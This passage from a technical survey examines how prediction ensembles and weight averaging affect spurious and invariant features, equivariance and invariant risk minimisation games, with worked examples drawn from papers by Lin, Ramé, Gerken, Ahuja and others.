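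For ridge regression, the link between averaging and regularisation is exact. *Generalized equivalences between subsampling and ridge regularization* (2023) shows that averaging many ridge models, each fitted to a random subsample, has the same effect as fitting one model with a suitably larger penalty. *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2024) extends this equivalence to shifted test data. It also shows that when features outnumber samples, the best penalty can be negative, which inflates coefficients instead of shrinking them. Averaging unpenalised models acts only like a positive penalty, so it cannot reach the optimum in those cases.

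A ridge penalty multiplies the coefficient along each principal direction of the training inputs by $s/(s+\lambda)$, where $s$ measures how much the inputs vary in that direction. This factor does not depend on whether a feature is reliable. With $\lambda=1$, a prominent background cue with $s=10$ keeps 91% of its weight, while a faint but reliable shape cue with $s=0.1$ keeps 9%. To the extent that averaging acts like this penalty, it favours the features that varied most in training, which may be spurious.

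## Theory: how averaging weighs invariant and spurious features

Bias and variance describe a model's predictions but not the features it uses to make them. The theories of spurious feature diversification and of run-invariant features use classifiers simple enough that one can trace each feature from the training data to the final score.

### A classifier that counts features

Lin and colleagues consider three classes: dogs, cows and camels. An image has several invariant and several spurious features. Each feature takes one of three values, and in training each value occurs with only one class. For example, the background is a floor for dogs, grass for cows and sand for camels, and the fur is black for dogs, dotted for cows and brown for camels. The vectors that represent these values have length 1 and are orthogonal to one another, so the features do not interfere. There is also a little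 noise.

In a new domain, the invariant features still match their classes. Each spurious feature keeps its training value with probability $1-p$. Otherwise, it takes a value drawn at random from the three possible values, including the old one. A dog's background therefore points to "dog" with probability $1-\frac{2p}{3}$, and to "cow" and "camel" with probability $\frac p3$ each. Spurious features change independently of one another. Each draw applies to a whole class, so in one new domain every dog might stand on grass. Accuracy here means expected accuracy over all such domains.

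Each member of the ensemble selects some of the features and fits a linear classifier to them with unlimited training data. Because the features are orthogonal and equally long, the classifier gives them equal weight. Apart from noise, a class's score is then the number of selected features that point to it. On the training domain, all selected features point to the right class, so every member is almost always correct.

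The earlier example of a brown-furred dog on grass corresponds to two members that each use two invariant and three spurious features, with none in common. Suppose one member's spurious features all point to "cow" and the other's all point to "camel". The first member then gives dog 2, cow 3 and camel 0, and the second gives dog 2, cow 0 and camel 3. The totals are 4 for dog and 3 each for cow and camel.

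### Counting the errors

A member with two invariant and three spurious features makes an outright error on dogs only if all three spurious features point to the same wrong class, which then wins by 3 to 2. Each of the two wrong classes wins in this way with probability $(p/3)^3$. If two spurious features point to one wrong class and the third points to the other, "dog" ties at 2 with the first of them. There are six such arrangements, each also with probability $(p/3)^3$. If even one spurious feature still points to "dog", the answer is right. Assuming that noise splits the ties evenly, the error is

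$$E_1 = 2\left(\frac p3\right)^3+\frac12\cdot 6\left(\frac p3\right)^3=\frac{5p^3}{27}.$$

An ensemble of two members with no features in common has four invariant and six spurious features. It makes an outright error if all six spurious features point to one wrong class, or if five do and the sixth points to the other wrong class. It ties if five point to one wrong class and the sixth to "dog", or if four point to one wrong class and two to the other. Adding these up gives

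$$E_2 = 14\left(\frac p3\right)^6+\frac12\left[12\left(\frac p3\right)^5\left(1-\frac{2p}3\right)+30\left(\frac p3\right)^6\right]=\frac{2p^5}{81}+\frac{17p^6}{729}.$$

Lin and colleagues state the same result for the ensemble, but their proposition incorrectly gives the error of a single member as $p^3/9$, which is the contribution of the ties alone. The proof in their appendix arrives at $5p^3/27$, which matches their simulation. At $p=0.9$, the simulated accuracy of a member was 0.866, while $5p^3/27$ predicts 0.865 and $p^3/9$ predicts 0.919. The mistake understates the benefit of averaging, which at $p=0.9$ lowers the error from 13.5% to 2.7%.

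Most of this gain comes from cases in which one member was already right. At $p=0.9$, both members are wrong with probability $0.135^2$, or about 1.8%, so cases in which averaging corrects an error made by both can account for at most 1.8 of the 10.8 percentage points gained. In this example, these corrections are a side effect of using more features. Lin and colleagues also found such corrections in fine-tuned CLIP.

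### More features in the same proportion

For larger numbers of features, Lin and colleagues use a normal approximation. A member with $n_v$ invariant and $n_s$ spurious features has an accuracy on new domains of about

$$F_p\!\left(\frac{n_v+(1-p)\,n_s}{\sqrt{n_s}}\right),$$

where $F_p$ is an increasing function that depends on $p$. The numerator is the expected lead of the right class over a wrong one, and the denominator is proportional to the typical random variation in that lead. Combining $M$ equally good members with no features in common multiplies the numerator by $M$ and the denominator by $\sqrt M$, so the ratio grows by a factor of $\sqrt M$.

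Averaging leaves the proportion of spurious features unchanged. In the earlier example, they make up three of the five features in a single member and six of the ten in the ensemble. Averaging helps because six spurious features that fail independently are less likely than three to give one wrong class a majority.

This is variance reduction at the level of features. The features a member uses vary randomly between runs, and the bias–variance decomposition already covers that variation. Lin and colleagues present the effect as something different because they associate variance with fitting noise in limited data, and their model has unlimited data. Their model adds a reason for members to agree in-domain and disagree elsewhere. In training, all features point to the same class, so a member's prediction is the same whichever ones it uses.

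The gain depends on spurious features pointing to different classes when they break. Suppose that a single random draw determined which class all the spurious features of dogs pointed to. If the draw gave a wrong class, the correct class would lose by 3 to 2 in a member and by 6 to 4 in the ensemble, so both would have an error of $2p/3$. Breaking at the same time is less of a problem. If all the spurious features broke together but then pointed to classes independently, the error would be $5p/27$ for a member and $35p/729$ for the ensemble, which would keep most of its advantage.

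Lin and colleagues accept that ensembles can fail in the worst case, where an adversary chooses the new domain so that every spurious feature points to the same wrong class. Their theory concerns average performance over randomly drawn domains, whereas most theory on invariant features concerns guarantees for the worst domain. The two are compatible, because an ensemble can do well on average and still fail in the worst domain.

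Adding a poor member can make an ensemble worse, even on average. At $p=0.9$, the ratio inside $F_p$ is 1.57 for a member with 5 invariant and 20 spurious features. Adding a second member with 20 other spurious features and no invariant ones lowers the ratio to 1.42, so the ensemble does worse than the first member alone. If the second member also has one new invariant feature, the ratio is 1.58 and the ensemble does slightly better. The formula assumes that the members' scores are on similar scales, since a very confident member would otherwise dominate the average.

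### Why runs learn different features

Lin and colleagues assume that members select different features. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) propose an explanation for this in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*. They argue that much real data is *multi-view*, meaning that several features are each enough to identify the class. For example, a car is recognisable by its wheels or its headlights, and some photographs show only one of them.

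Their simplest example has two classes with two features each. Both features of the class appear in 80% of the images, only the first appears in 10%, and only the second appears in the other 10%. Every image also contains one feature of the other class at a tenth of the normal strength.

Training starts from random weights and first strengthens one of each class's two features. The initial weights determine which one. One feature per class is enough to classify 90% of the training images. Once the network classifies these with a large margin, they contribute almost nothing to the gradient. The other 10% are too few for the network to learn the second feature, so it memorises them by their noise. It ends with 100% accuracy on the training images and 90% on new ones.

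Different training runs may learn different features of the same class. If each run independently learns one of a class's two features with equal probability, an ensemble of five runs has both with probability $\frac{15}{16}$. A front view of a car shows headlights but no wheels, so members that learned only wheels give it a car score near zero. One member that learned headlights is then enough to outweigh the faint traces of the other class.

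Allen-Zhu and Li prove a general version for a two-layer network and many classes. Let $\mu$ be the fraction of images that show only one of their class's features clearly. With high probability, a single network has a test error between $0.49\mu$ and $0.51\mu$, because it misclassifies about half of those images. An ensemble of a modest number of networks has an error of at most $0.001\mu$, and so does a single network that is also trained to reproduce the ensemble's outputs. One network can therefore represent all the features, but ordinary training ends before it learns them all.

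In one of their experiments, ten networks had an average accuracy of 76.4% on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and their ensemble reached 81.1%. Training the sum of ten such networks as one large model gave only 73.2%, so the ensemble's advantage did not come from its size. The order was reversed for models restricted to the kernel regime, which the variance proof for Diverse Weight Averaging assumes. On the simpler CIFAR-10, an ensemble of ten such models reached 73.3%, and training their sum directly gave 74.7%. Kernel theory therefore fails to explain an important part of how ensembles of real networks behave.

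Allen-Zhu and Li also argue that ensembles usually don't work by reducing variance. They note that networks trained with different seeds have almost the same test accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points on CIFAR-100. This rules out a few badly trained runs as the explanation, but not variance in the predictions. In their example, two networks that learned opposite features in both classes each have 90% accuracy but disagree on 20% of the images. Their experiments on artificial Gaussian data are stronger evidence, because averaging reduced the variance there but generally did not raise accuracy. The structure of the data therefore matters too.

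The theory has three limits for unseen domains. First, it assumes that all features are reliable and that test images come from the training distribution. Grass could be one of the "views" of a cow, and the theory would treat it the same as the cow's shape. Second, the random choice of features comes from the initial weights, which fine-tuned networks largely share. Differences between their runs must come from data order and training settings, and the theory does not cover how much variety these produce. Third, the proof allows one feature to be somewhat stronger than the other, but if a spurious feature is far easier to learn, networks might learn it instead of the other feature in every run.

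### Weight averages and rarely learned features

So far each member has computed its own scores. In *WARM*, Ramé and colleagues show how averaging weights changes the calculation, using a two-class version of Lin and colleagues' classifier. The labels are $y=\pm1$, and a vector $z_j$ represents feature $j$. Here $p_j$ is the probability that a run *learns* feature $j$, and no feature breaks.

The classifier has two layers. The first either passes feature $j$ on or blocks it, so its weight $f_j$ is 1 or 0. The second fits the features it receives, so its weight for feature $j$ is also $f_j$. The feature therefore contributes $f_j\cdot f_j\cdot y|z_j|^2$ to the score. Within a single run, this equals $y|z_j|^2$ if the run learned the feature and zero if not.

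A prediction ensemble averages these products. With many members, the average of $f_j\cdot f_j$ is the fraction of runs that learned the feature, $p_j$. A weight average takes the mean of each layer first. Each mean is $p_j$, so the product is $p_j^2$:

$$r_{\mathrm{ENS}}(x)\to y\sum_j p_j\,|z_j|^2,\qquad r_{\mathrm{WA}}(x)\to y\sum_j p_j^2\,|z_j|^2.$$

A feature that every run learns keeps its full weight in both the ensemble and the weight average. If only one run in five learns it, its weight is 0.2 in the ensemble and 0.04 in the weight average. Ramé and colleagues add that in a network with $L$ layers the weight would be $p_j^L$, where $p_j$ is the fraction of runs that learn the feature, because the feature has to pass through every averaged layer. For three layers, that is 0.008.

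These are the limits as the number of members grows. With $M$ independent members, the expected weight in a two-layer weight average is $p_j^2+p_j(1-p_j)/M$. For $p_j=0.2$, this is 0.12 with two members and 0.056 with ten. Adding members lowers the expected weight toward $p_j^2$, but never below it.

Lin and colleagues had already found the same effect for two members. In a prediction ensemble, a feature that both members learned counts twice as much as a feature that only one learned, but in a weight average it counts four times as much. This may explain why weight averages sometimes beat ensembles on new domains.

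### How far the result applies to fine-tuned networks

The squared weight depends on a feature being absent from both layers in runs that did not learn it, but a fine-tuned network starts with many features already in place. Lin and colleagues find that, for a two-layer network near its pre-trained weights, a weight average differs from a prediction ensemble by a term that multiplies the changes in the two layers, plus a small error.

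Suppose, for example, that a pre-trained network has a feature with strength 1 in both layers, and one run in five raises both strengths to 1.1. The product rises from 1 to 1.21 in those runs, so the ensemble's average is $1+0.2\times0.21=1.042$. The weight average has a strength of 1.02 in each layer, so its product is 1.0404, which keeps 96% of the ensemble's increase. For a feature that is new in both layers, the weight average would keep 20%.

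If fine-tuning mostly adjusts existing features, weight averages and ensembles should affect those features in almost the same way. The $p^2$ rule is more relevant to combinations that a run learns from scratch, possibly including those it uses to memorise wrongly labelled examples. Ramé and colleagues tested memorisation by corrupting labels. The $p^L$ rule needs the even stronger assumption that the feature is new in every layer.

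### Run-invariant and domain-invariant features

Ramé and colleagues' model has no domains, so it does not support their claim that their result connects ensembling with the search for invariant features. In the model, every feature predicts the label equally well in all data, and features differ only in their size and in how often training runs learn them. "Invariant" can therefore only mean that a feature is learned consistently across runs.

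Suppose all features have the same size and every run learns one feature that is reliable in a new domain. Each run also learns each of five noise features with probability 0.2. The noise features' total weight, relative to the reliable feature's, is 1.0 in a prediction ensemble and 0.2 in a two-layer weight average. In this example, weight averaging reduces the relative weight of the noise features, as Ramé and colleagues hope.

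Now suppose that every run learns a spurious feature, such as a green background, but learns an invariant feature, such as the animal's shape, with probability 0.6. The relative weight of the invariant feature is 0.6 in the ensemble but 0.36 in the weight average, or 0.216 with three layers. Weight averaging therefore makes the model rely more on the background than ensembling does.

The difference can change the prediction. Suppose there are two such invariant features, and a new domain reverses the spurious one. The ensemble's score for the right class is $0.6+0.6-1=0.2$, so it predicts correctly, while the weight average's score is $0.36+0.36-1=-0.28$, so it predicts incorrectly.

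The general formulas of Lin and colleagues show the same dependence. In one simulation, two members each had 5 invariant and 20 spurious features, and shared 4 of the invariant features and 1 of the spurious ones. With a breaking probability of $p=0.9$, the members had accuracies of about 0.94, the ensemble 0.989 and the weight average 0.999. If the members instead shared 4 spurious features and no invariant ones, the ratio inside $F_p$ would be 1.57 for each member, 2.02 for the ensemble and 1.51 for the weight average, so averaging the weights would be slightly worse than using either member alone.

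Lin and colleagues expect the favourable case to be more common. They reason that there are few invariant features and many spurious ones, so two runs are more likely to share the invariant ones. They cite studies in which ordinary fine-tuning always learned some invariant features, but they call this reasoning a conjecture. The argument would fail if one spurious feature were much easier to learn than the rest.

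Parascandolo, Neitz and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Explanations That Are Hard to Vary*, start from that less favourable assumption, that shortcuts are easy to find and the invariant mechanism may be hard to learn. Their example is two second-hand books of chess puzzles. In one, red arrows show the solutions, and in the other, a previous owner has written them by hand. A student can solve every puzzle in both books by following the arrows and the handwriting, but this doesn't help with a third book, whereas learning to play chess works for all three.

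Their remedy, the *AND-mask*, compares the gradients from different domains during training and updates a weight only if enough of them agree on whether it should go up or down. Arrows help only with the first book and handwriting only with the second, so the gradients from the two books should not agree on either shortcut. Ramé and colleagues use the same term for the effect of weight averaging, but the AND-mask requires agreement between domains, whereas weight averaging favours agreement between runs. If every run trains on both books and learns both shortcuts, a weight average keeps both.

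The AND-mask and weight averaging also scale differently. When gradients are purely random, the AND-mask reduces the expected squared size of a training step exponentially as the number of domains grows, while ordinary gradient averaging reduces it only in inverse proportion to that number. In the theory of weight averaging, the exponent is the number of layers, so adding runs or training domains does not increase it.

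The distinction between the two kinds of agreement also shows up in trained language models. Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023), in *Fuse to Forget*, fine-tuned copies of BERT to judge whether film reviews were positive. In part of the training data, they inserted special tokens that determined the label by a simple, spurious rule, such as which token came first. Each copy learned its rule with over 95% accuracy.

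When two copies had learned different rules, the average of their weights still classified reviews well but had largely lost both rules. An average of six copies, each with its own rule, followed the rules at about chance level and classified reviews slightly better than the individual copies did. Zaman and colleagues then trained two copies that shared one rule and differed in another. The average lost the rules that only one copy had learned but kept the shared rule, a run-invariant but entirely spurious feature, with only a small drop in accuracy.

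This experiment supports the idea that weight averaging weakens whatever the members do not share, but it does not establish the $p^2$ rule. If only one of six members uses a shortcut, a prediction ensemble would also reduce that shortcut's weight to a sixth, which may already be too little to override the text of the review. The members' shortcuts also differed by design because the members trained on different data, whereas runs that train on the same data may learn the same shortcuts.

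## Theory: when an average of models is itself invariant

Whether an average of models keeps an invariance depends on what "invariant" means and on whether one averages predictions or weights. Run-invariance is the simplest case, because a feature that every run learns keeps its full strength in both kinds of average. Under the other senses, which compare inputs or domains instead of runs, an average can lose an invariance that all the models have or gain one that none of them has.

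### Transformations of the input

Suppose every member of a prediction ensemble gives the same output for an input $x$ and its transformed version $T(x)$. The ensemble then averages the same numbers in both cases, so it is also exactly invariant, for any architecture and number of members.

Averaging weights does not always preserve this kind of invariance. Take two networks with one input and two hidden units each, where $\mathrm{relu}(z)$ is $z$ if $z$ is positive and zero otherwise:

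$$f_1(x)=\mathrm{relu}(x)+\mathrm{relu}(-x),\qquad f_2(x)=\mathrm{relu}(4x)+2\,\mathrm{relu}(-2x).$$

The first equals $|x|$ and the second $4|x|$, so flipping the sign of $x$ changes neither. Their first-layer weights are $(1,-1)$ and $(4,-2)$, and their output weights are $(1,1)$ and $(1,2)$. Averaging each layer gives

$$f_{\mathrm{WA}}(x)=\mathrm{relu}(2.5x)+1.5\,\mathrm{relu}(-1.5x),$$

which is 2.5 at $x=1$ and 2.25 at $x=-1$. The prediction ensemble gives 2.5 at both points.

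The problem is that $f_2$ has asymmetric weights, even though its output is symmetric. If we instead write the same function as $2\,\mathrm{relu}(2x)+2\,\mathrm{relu}(-2x)$, its two units mirror each other, and averaging its weights with those of $f_1$ gives $2.25|x|$, which is symmetric.

Huang, Flinth and Gerken (2026), in *Boosting Data Augmentation with Stochastic Weight Averaging*, give the general result that weight averaging preserves a symmetry if every layer respects it and it acts on the hidden units in the same way in all the averaged networks. The weights of each network then satisfy the same set of linear equations, and any average of solutions to linear equations is also a solution. Architectures with built-in symmetry meet this condition, but networks that have learned the symmetry from data may not.

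### Feature distributions and best classifiers

In the second sense, features are domain-invariant if their distribution is the same in every domain. Suppose one member computes a feature $Z_1$ that follows a standard normal distribution in domains A and B, and the other computes $Z_2$, which equals $Z_1$ in A and $-Z_1$ in B. Since the normal distribution is symmetric, $Z_2$ is also standard normal in both domains, so both features are invariant. But their average $(Z_1+Z_2)/2$ is not invariant, because it is standard normal in A and always zero in B, so any non-zero value must come from A.

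Alignment methods that train each member separately control only the distribution of that member's features. For the average to be invariant in general, the *joint* distribution of all members' features must also stay the same across domains. An average can also be invariant when its members are not. For example, if two members' features are $U+D$ and $U-D$, where $U$ has the same distribution everywhere and $D$ is 1 in domain A and 0 in domain B, neither member is invariant, but their average, $U$, is.

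Averaging features can also destroy stable information. If one encoder represents an animal's shape by $S$ and another by $-S$, each preserves all the information in $S$, but their average is zero. A prediction ensemble avoids this problem because each member has its own classifier, which learns the sign that its encoder uses.

The third sense, from Arjovsky and colleagues, requires the best classifier on top of the features to be the same in every domain. If several classifiers use the same features and each is optimal in every domain, then their average is also optimal for squared error or cross-entropy. If they use different features, the average may not be optimal. Suppose the label is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and two models each see a different cue that matches the label 75% of the time in both domains. Under squared error, the best prediction from one cue is $+0.5$ or $-0.5$,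 depending on the cue, in both domains. Suppose also that the cues are always wrong together in domain A, but their errors are independent in domain B. When both cues point to $+1$, the average prediction is 0.5 in either domain, but the expected label is 0.5 in A and 0.8 in B. The best prediction given the average therefore depends on the domain.

This loss of invariance does not increase the error. Each member has an expected squared error of 0.75 in both domains, while the average has 0.75 in A and 0.66 in B. Averaging can improve predictions on a new domain without producing an invariant predictor, so better accuracy alone is weak evidence of invariance.

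### A symmetric ensemble of asymmetric networks

For any function $f$, the mean of $f(x)$ and $f(-x)$ does not change when $x$ changes sign. An ensemble can have the same property if every possible member is as likely as its mirror image. *Data augmentation*, which adds transformed copies of the training examples, can make them equally likely.

The results below cover *equivariance*, a generalisation of invariance in which the output transforms along with the input. If a photo of an apple is rotated, a model that outlines the apple should rotate the outline, while a model that names the fruit should give the same answer. A model $f$ is equivariant if $f(gx)=g f(x)$ for every transformation $g$ in a *group*, a set of transformations that contains the inverse of each member and the result of applying any two in turn. The four rotations of an image by multiples of 90° form a group.

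Gerken and Kessel (2024), in *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles*, prove that the average prediction of infinitely wide networks, taken over all random initialisations rather than a finite number, is exactly equivariant if the networks train on all transformed copies of the data. The individual networks are generally not equivariant.

Their proof uses the kernel regime, in which the mean prediction after training for time $t$ has a closed formula for squared-error loss:

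$$\bar f_t(x)=K(x,X)\,K(X,X)^{-1}\big(I-e^{-\eta K(X,X)t}\big)\,Y.$$

Here $K$ is the neural tangent kernel, $X$ and $Y$ are the training inputs and labels, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. For fully connected networks and invariant labels, the proof has three steps:

1. The kernel does not change if the same transformation applies to both its inputs, so $K(gx,gx')=K(x,x')$. Rotating two images together leaves their similarity unchanged.
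2. Rotating every image in a fully augmented training set only puts the set in a different order. By the first step, reordering the rows of $K(X,X)$ in this way has the same effect as reordering its columns. The reordering can therefore move past the kernel matrix, its inverse and its exponential in the formula.
3. Replacing $x$ with $gx$ reorders the entries of $K(x,X)$. The second step moves that reordering through the formula until it acts on the labels $Y$. All rotated copies of an image have the same label, so $Y$ stays the same, and so does the prediction.

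In the smallest example, the training set contains the input 1 and its flipped copy $-1$, both with label 1. At the end of training, the mean prediction is

$$\bar f(x)=\frac{K(x,1)+K(x,-1)}{K(1,1)+K(1,-1)}.$$

Flipping the sign of $x$ swaps the two terms in the numerator and leaves the sum unchanged.

The argument holds for every input $x$ and at every point in training. An ensemble trained only on rotated photographs would therefore give the same answer for every rotation of a sketch. That answer could still be wrong, and the theorem does not guarantee that a sketch of an elephant gets the same answer as a photograph of one.

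The theorem also applies only to transformations that form a group, and someone has to know them to generate the copies, unless the training data already contain all the copies. Turning a photograph into a pencil sketch discards its colours and cannot be undone, so it does not belong to any group. Adding sketch-like copies to the training data may help in practice, but that does not follow from the theorem.

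### Finite ensembles

A real ensemble has a limited number of members. In the infinite-width limit, Gerken and Kessel show that the average of $M$ members is within $\delta$ of the exact mean, with probability at least $1-\epsilon$, if

$$M>-\frac{2\,\Sigma_t(x)}{\delta^2}\,\ln\!\big(\sqrt\pi\,\epsilon\big),$$

where $\Sigma_t(x)$ is the variance of the members' predictions at $x$. For a variance of 1, an error of at most 0.1 and a probability of 95%, this gives 485 members, and halving the permitted error quadruples the number. Since the spread between runs usually grows away from the training data, an ensemble may need more members to be invariant on a new domain than on familiar data.

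For a continuous group such as all rotations, training can include only some of the transformations. The deviation from invariance is at most proportional to the largest gap between a transformation in the group and the nearest one in training. With 4 evenly spaced rotations, an angle can be up to 45° from the nearest training angle, and with 16, up to 11.25°. The paper gives no bound for the effect of finite width. Its analysis also doesn't cover the common practice of drawing new random augmentations in each pass, because the formula assumes a fixed training set.

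Gerken and Kessel tested the theory on the Ising model, a grid of spins whose energy does not change when the grid rotates by 90°. They trained ensembles of 100 to 10,000 fully connected networks to predict the energy of a 5 × 5 grid, and measured how much the prediction varied across the four rotations, relative to a typical energy. On random inputs far outside the training distribution, the variation was about 82% for individual networks and 0.8% for large ensembles of wide networks.

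They also trained convolutional networks on rotated images of clothing from FashionMNIST, and tested them on handwritten digits, a domain absent from training. They counted how many rotated copies of a digit received the same class as the original:

| Rotations in the group | Single networks | Ensemble of 100 | Network with built-in symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.41 | 3.85 | 4.00 |
| 8 | 6.73 | 7.72 | 7.71 |
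| 16 | 12.77 | 15.24 | 15.08 |

The purpose-built network fell short of 8 and 16 because rotating a pixel image by less than 90° requires interpolation, which alters the image slightly. Larger groups required more ensemble members to reach the same degree of invariance. The ensemble trained on 16 rotations also kept the same prediction for over 90% of randomly chosen angles.

These networks could only predict types of clothing, so none could classify a digit correctly. An ensemble would still get a perfect invariance score if it labelled a 7 as a sandal at every angle. The experiment therefore shows that an ensemble can be invariant on an unseen domain without being accurate on it. In a more realistic test on images of colorectal tissue, ensembles of 5 and 20 networks were again more invariant than their members on artificial inputs outside the training distribution.

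### Networks of finite width

*Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (Nordenfors and Flinth, 2024) shows that the result does not depend on infinite width. The proof uses the mirror-image idea directly, and also covers compact continuous groups (such as rotations), stochastic gradient descent and random augmentation.

Rotating a network's input has the same effect as transforming its weights. In a fully connected network, for example, one can rotate the pattern of first-layer weights instead of the image. Every network therefore has a twin whose output on $x$ is the original's output on the rotated $x$. On augmented data, twins have the same loss, and their gradients are rotated versions of each other, so networks that start training as twins remain twins. With random batches, a given pair may not remain twins, but the symmetry still holds for the distribution of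 runs. If twins are equally likely at the start, they are equally likely at every later step, and the average over all runs is equivariant.

The theorem has two main conditions. First, the distribution of initial weights must be symmetric, as it is for the usual independent Gaussian weights in most architectures. Second, transforming the weights of any network the architecture allows must give another network it allows. A convolutional network with square filters meets this condition for 90° rotations, because a rotated square filter still fits in the square, but a network whose filters cover an asymmetric patch of pixels does not. The loss and the non-linear functions between layers must also respect the symmetry, and the architecture must allow at least one equivariant network.

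Nordenfors and Flinth tested these conditions with ensembles of 1,000 small convolutional networks, trained on handwritten digits with random 90° rotations and tested on greyscale photographs from CIFAR-10. With symmetric filters, an average of 3.89 of an image's four rotated copies received the same prediction. With asymmetric filters and the usual initial weights, the average was 3.66. It rose to 3.82 when the corners that broke the filters' symmetry were set to zero at the start. This order fits the theory, but the theory does not fully explain why the ensembles that violated its conditions came so close to invariance. Ensembles that started without a symmetric distribution also became more invariant during training, which the theorem neither predicts nor rules out.

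The first condition usually fails for the fine-tuned models in domain generalisation. If all runs start from the same pre-trained network, the initial distribution is a single point, which is symmetric only if that network already is. Independent random starts satisfy the condition, but averaging the weights of the resulting networks usually doesn't work. The mean of the weights over all such runs is exactly symmetric but useless, because the units of a hidden layer are interchangeable. They all have the same mean weights, so the averaged layer consists of identical copies of one unit.

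The twin argument also suggests a way to get the same invariance from a single training run, by averaging one network's outputs over all four rotations of an image. This average is exactly invariant to those rotations. An ensemble over random starts is only approximately invariant, although it also reduces the other variation between runs.

In *Equivariance and Augmentation for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Dong, Flinth and Gerken (2026) look for a method that needs less compute. They use Bayesian networks, which learn a probability distribution over weights in one training run and predict by averaging over networks drawn from that distribution. If the prior, the distribution assumed before seeing the data, is symmetric and training starts from a symmetric distribution, then under mild conditions the distribution stays symmetric and the exact average is equivariant. With a finite number of draws,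 the bound on the additional error is proportional to one over the square root of that number.

### Weight averages from a single run

Huang and colleagues ask whether averaging snapshots from one run can have a similar effect. They model the end of training as random motion of the weights around a minimum of the loss. Batch sampling noise pushes the weights away from the minimum, and the gradient pulls them back. If the training data include all transformed copies and the minimum is itself symmetric, the motion splits into two independent parts, one that preserves the symmetry and one that breaks it. Averaging $T$ widely spaced snapshots reduces the expected excess loss from both parts by a factor of about $T$.

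They then compare how much averaging reduces the symmetry-breaking loss with how much it reduces the total loss. Their theorem gives a lower bound on the ratio of these reductions for wide, well-trained networks and long averaging. In a test with four rotations, where the weights at the minimum were known, the bound was about 1.31, and the measured ratio rose above it and stayed there. The ratio was smaller for larger groups but stayed above 1.

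In experiments with augmented image data, weight averaging also made predictions more consistent across rotations for every combination of network and dataset, by up to 8.14 percentage points. Consistency improved even in a case where accuracy fell slightly, which supports the idea that averaging benefits symmetry specifically, beyond reducing loss in general. However, the theory assumes that training is already near a symmetric solution. Averaging then removes noise around that solution but does not create the symmetry. If the snapshots moved around a solution that relied on green backgrounds, the same calculation would bring their average closer to that solution.

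### Invariant Risk Minimization Games

In Ahuja and colleagues' method, each training domain adjusts one classifier in a shared average, which builds the third kind of invariance into the average itself. A *Nash equilibrium* is the point where no domain can gain by changing only its own classifier.

Ahuja and colleagues prove that the average of the models at an equilibrium is an invariant predictor, and that every invariant predictor corresponds to an equilibrium. The main condition is that adding two allowed classifiers, or multiplying one by a constant, gives another allowed classifier. Linear classifiers without limits on their weights satisfy this condition.

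The proof rests on the fact that any one classifier can completely offset the others. With $M$ domains, suppose that some classifier $w'$ would give domain $e$ a lower loss than the current average. Setting

$$w_e = M w' - \sum_{q\neq e} w_q$$

makes the average equal to $w'$, so the current position was not an equilibrium. For example, if one of two classifiers gives a feature a coefficient of 0.2 and the other domain's best coefficient is 0.9, its classifier can use 1.6 to bring the average to 0.9. An equilibrium is therefore possible only if the same average is best for every domain, which is exactly the constraint in invariant risk minimisation. Conversely, if the average is best for every domain, no change to one classifier can help.

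An ensemble over random seeds has no such mechanism, because each member separately minimises the loss on the pooled data. The game requires knowing which domain each example came from, and the domains must differ in how the spurious feature relates to the label.

### Experiments and missing equilibria

Ahuja and colleagues compared their game with ordinary training and the original invariance penalty on Colored MNIST, a two-class task in which the relation between colour and label reverses at test time. The best possible accuracy without using colour is 75%. On the test domain, ordinary training reached 10.5% and the penalty reached 62.8%. The game reached 59.9% with the raw image as its representation and 49.1% with a learned one. Its results varied less between runs, with standard deviations of 2.7 and 3.4 points against 9.6 for the penalty. On a coloured version of FashionMNIST, the two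 versions of the game reached 69.3% and 70.2%, compared with 55.3% for the penalty.

Some of these results show only that the method stopped using the misleading cue, and a predictor can become invariant by learning very little. On a third dataset, which contains simple coloured shapes, the two versions scored 48.6% and 50.0%, no better than guessing, although a network trained on uncoloured images reached 67.0%.

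The training procedure, in which the classifiers take turns updating, also did not converge. On the coloured clothing images, the average alternated between two states. In one it relied heavily on colour and had a training accuracy of about 88%, and in the other it hardly used colour and had an accuracy of about 75%. Ahuja and colleagues stopped training in the second state, using an accuracy threshold they chose by looking at the curve, so the model they reported was one point in a cycle rather than the equilibrium the theorem describes.

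In *Linear Regression Games*, Ahuja, Shanmugam and Dhurandhar (2020) explain why a cycle can arise. They study linear regression with two domains, no learned representation, and a predictor that adds the two domains' coefficients instead of averaging them. If the best coefficients differ between the domains, the game has no equilibrium in which each domain settles on fixed coefficients. Suppose the best total coefficient on a feature is 0.91 in one domain and 0.95 in the other, as with the side effect in Arjovsky and colleagues' example. Each update to the first domain's model brings the total to 0.91, and each update to the second's brings it back to 0.95, so the first coefficient falls by 0.04 per round and the second rises by 0.04, without end.

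The follow-up paper removes this problem by limiting the size of every coefficient, which guarantees an equilibrium. Under the further assumption that features with changing coefficients are uncorrelated with all other features, a feature's total coefficient is zero if its best coefficients have opposite signs in the two domains. If they have the same sign, the total is the one closer to zero. A feature with coefficients of 0.5 and −0.3 therefore gets a total of zero, while one with 0.5 and 0.3 keeps a coefficient of 0.3, even if it is spurious. By comparison, averaging two models trained separately on the two domains would give these features coefficients of 0.1 and 0.4.

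When a feature disappears in this game, both members still use it. One gives it the largest positive coefficient allowed and the other the largest negative one, so the two cancel in the sum. As with the ensembles of rotated networks, only the combination is invariant. In a small test with one causal feature and one side effect, where the ideal coefficients were 1 and 0, the limited game found 0.95 and 0.05, while ordinary regression found 0.34 and 0.67. The paper's main guarantee does not cover the side effect in this test, so the result is evidence that the game can work outside the proven setting, but only on one simple problem.

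*Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (Yoshida and Naganuma, 2024) tested the original game by measuring calibration instead. A model is *calibrated* if, for example, 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. A predictor that is invariant in the third sense should be equally over-confident or under-confident in every domain. On Colored MNIST, the game's calibration was often much worse in the test domain than in training, and was unstable across settings. Yoshida and Naganuma suggest that the separate classifiers overfit their own domains.

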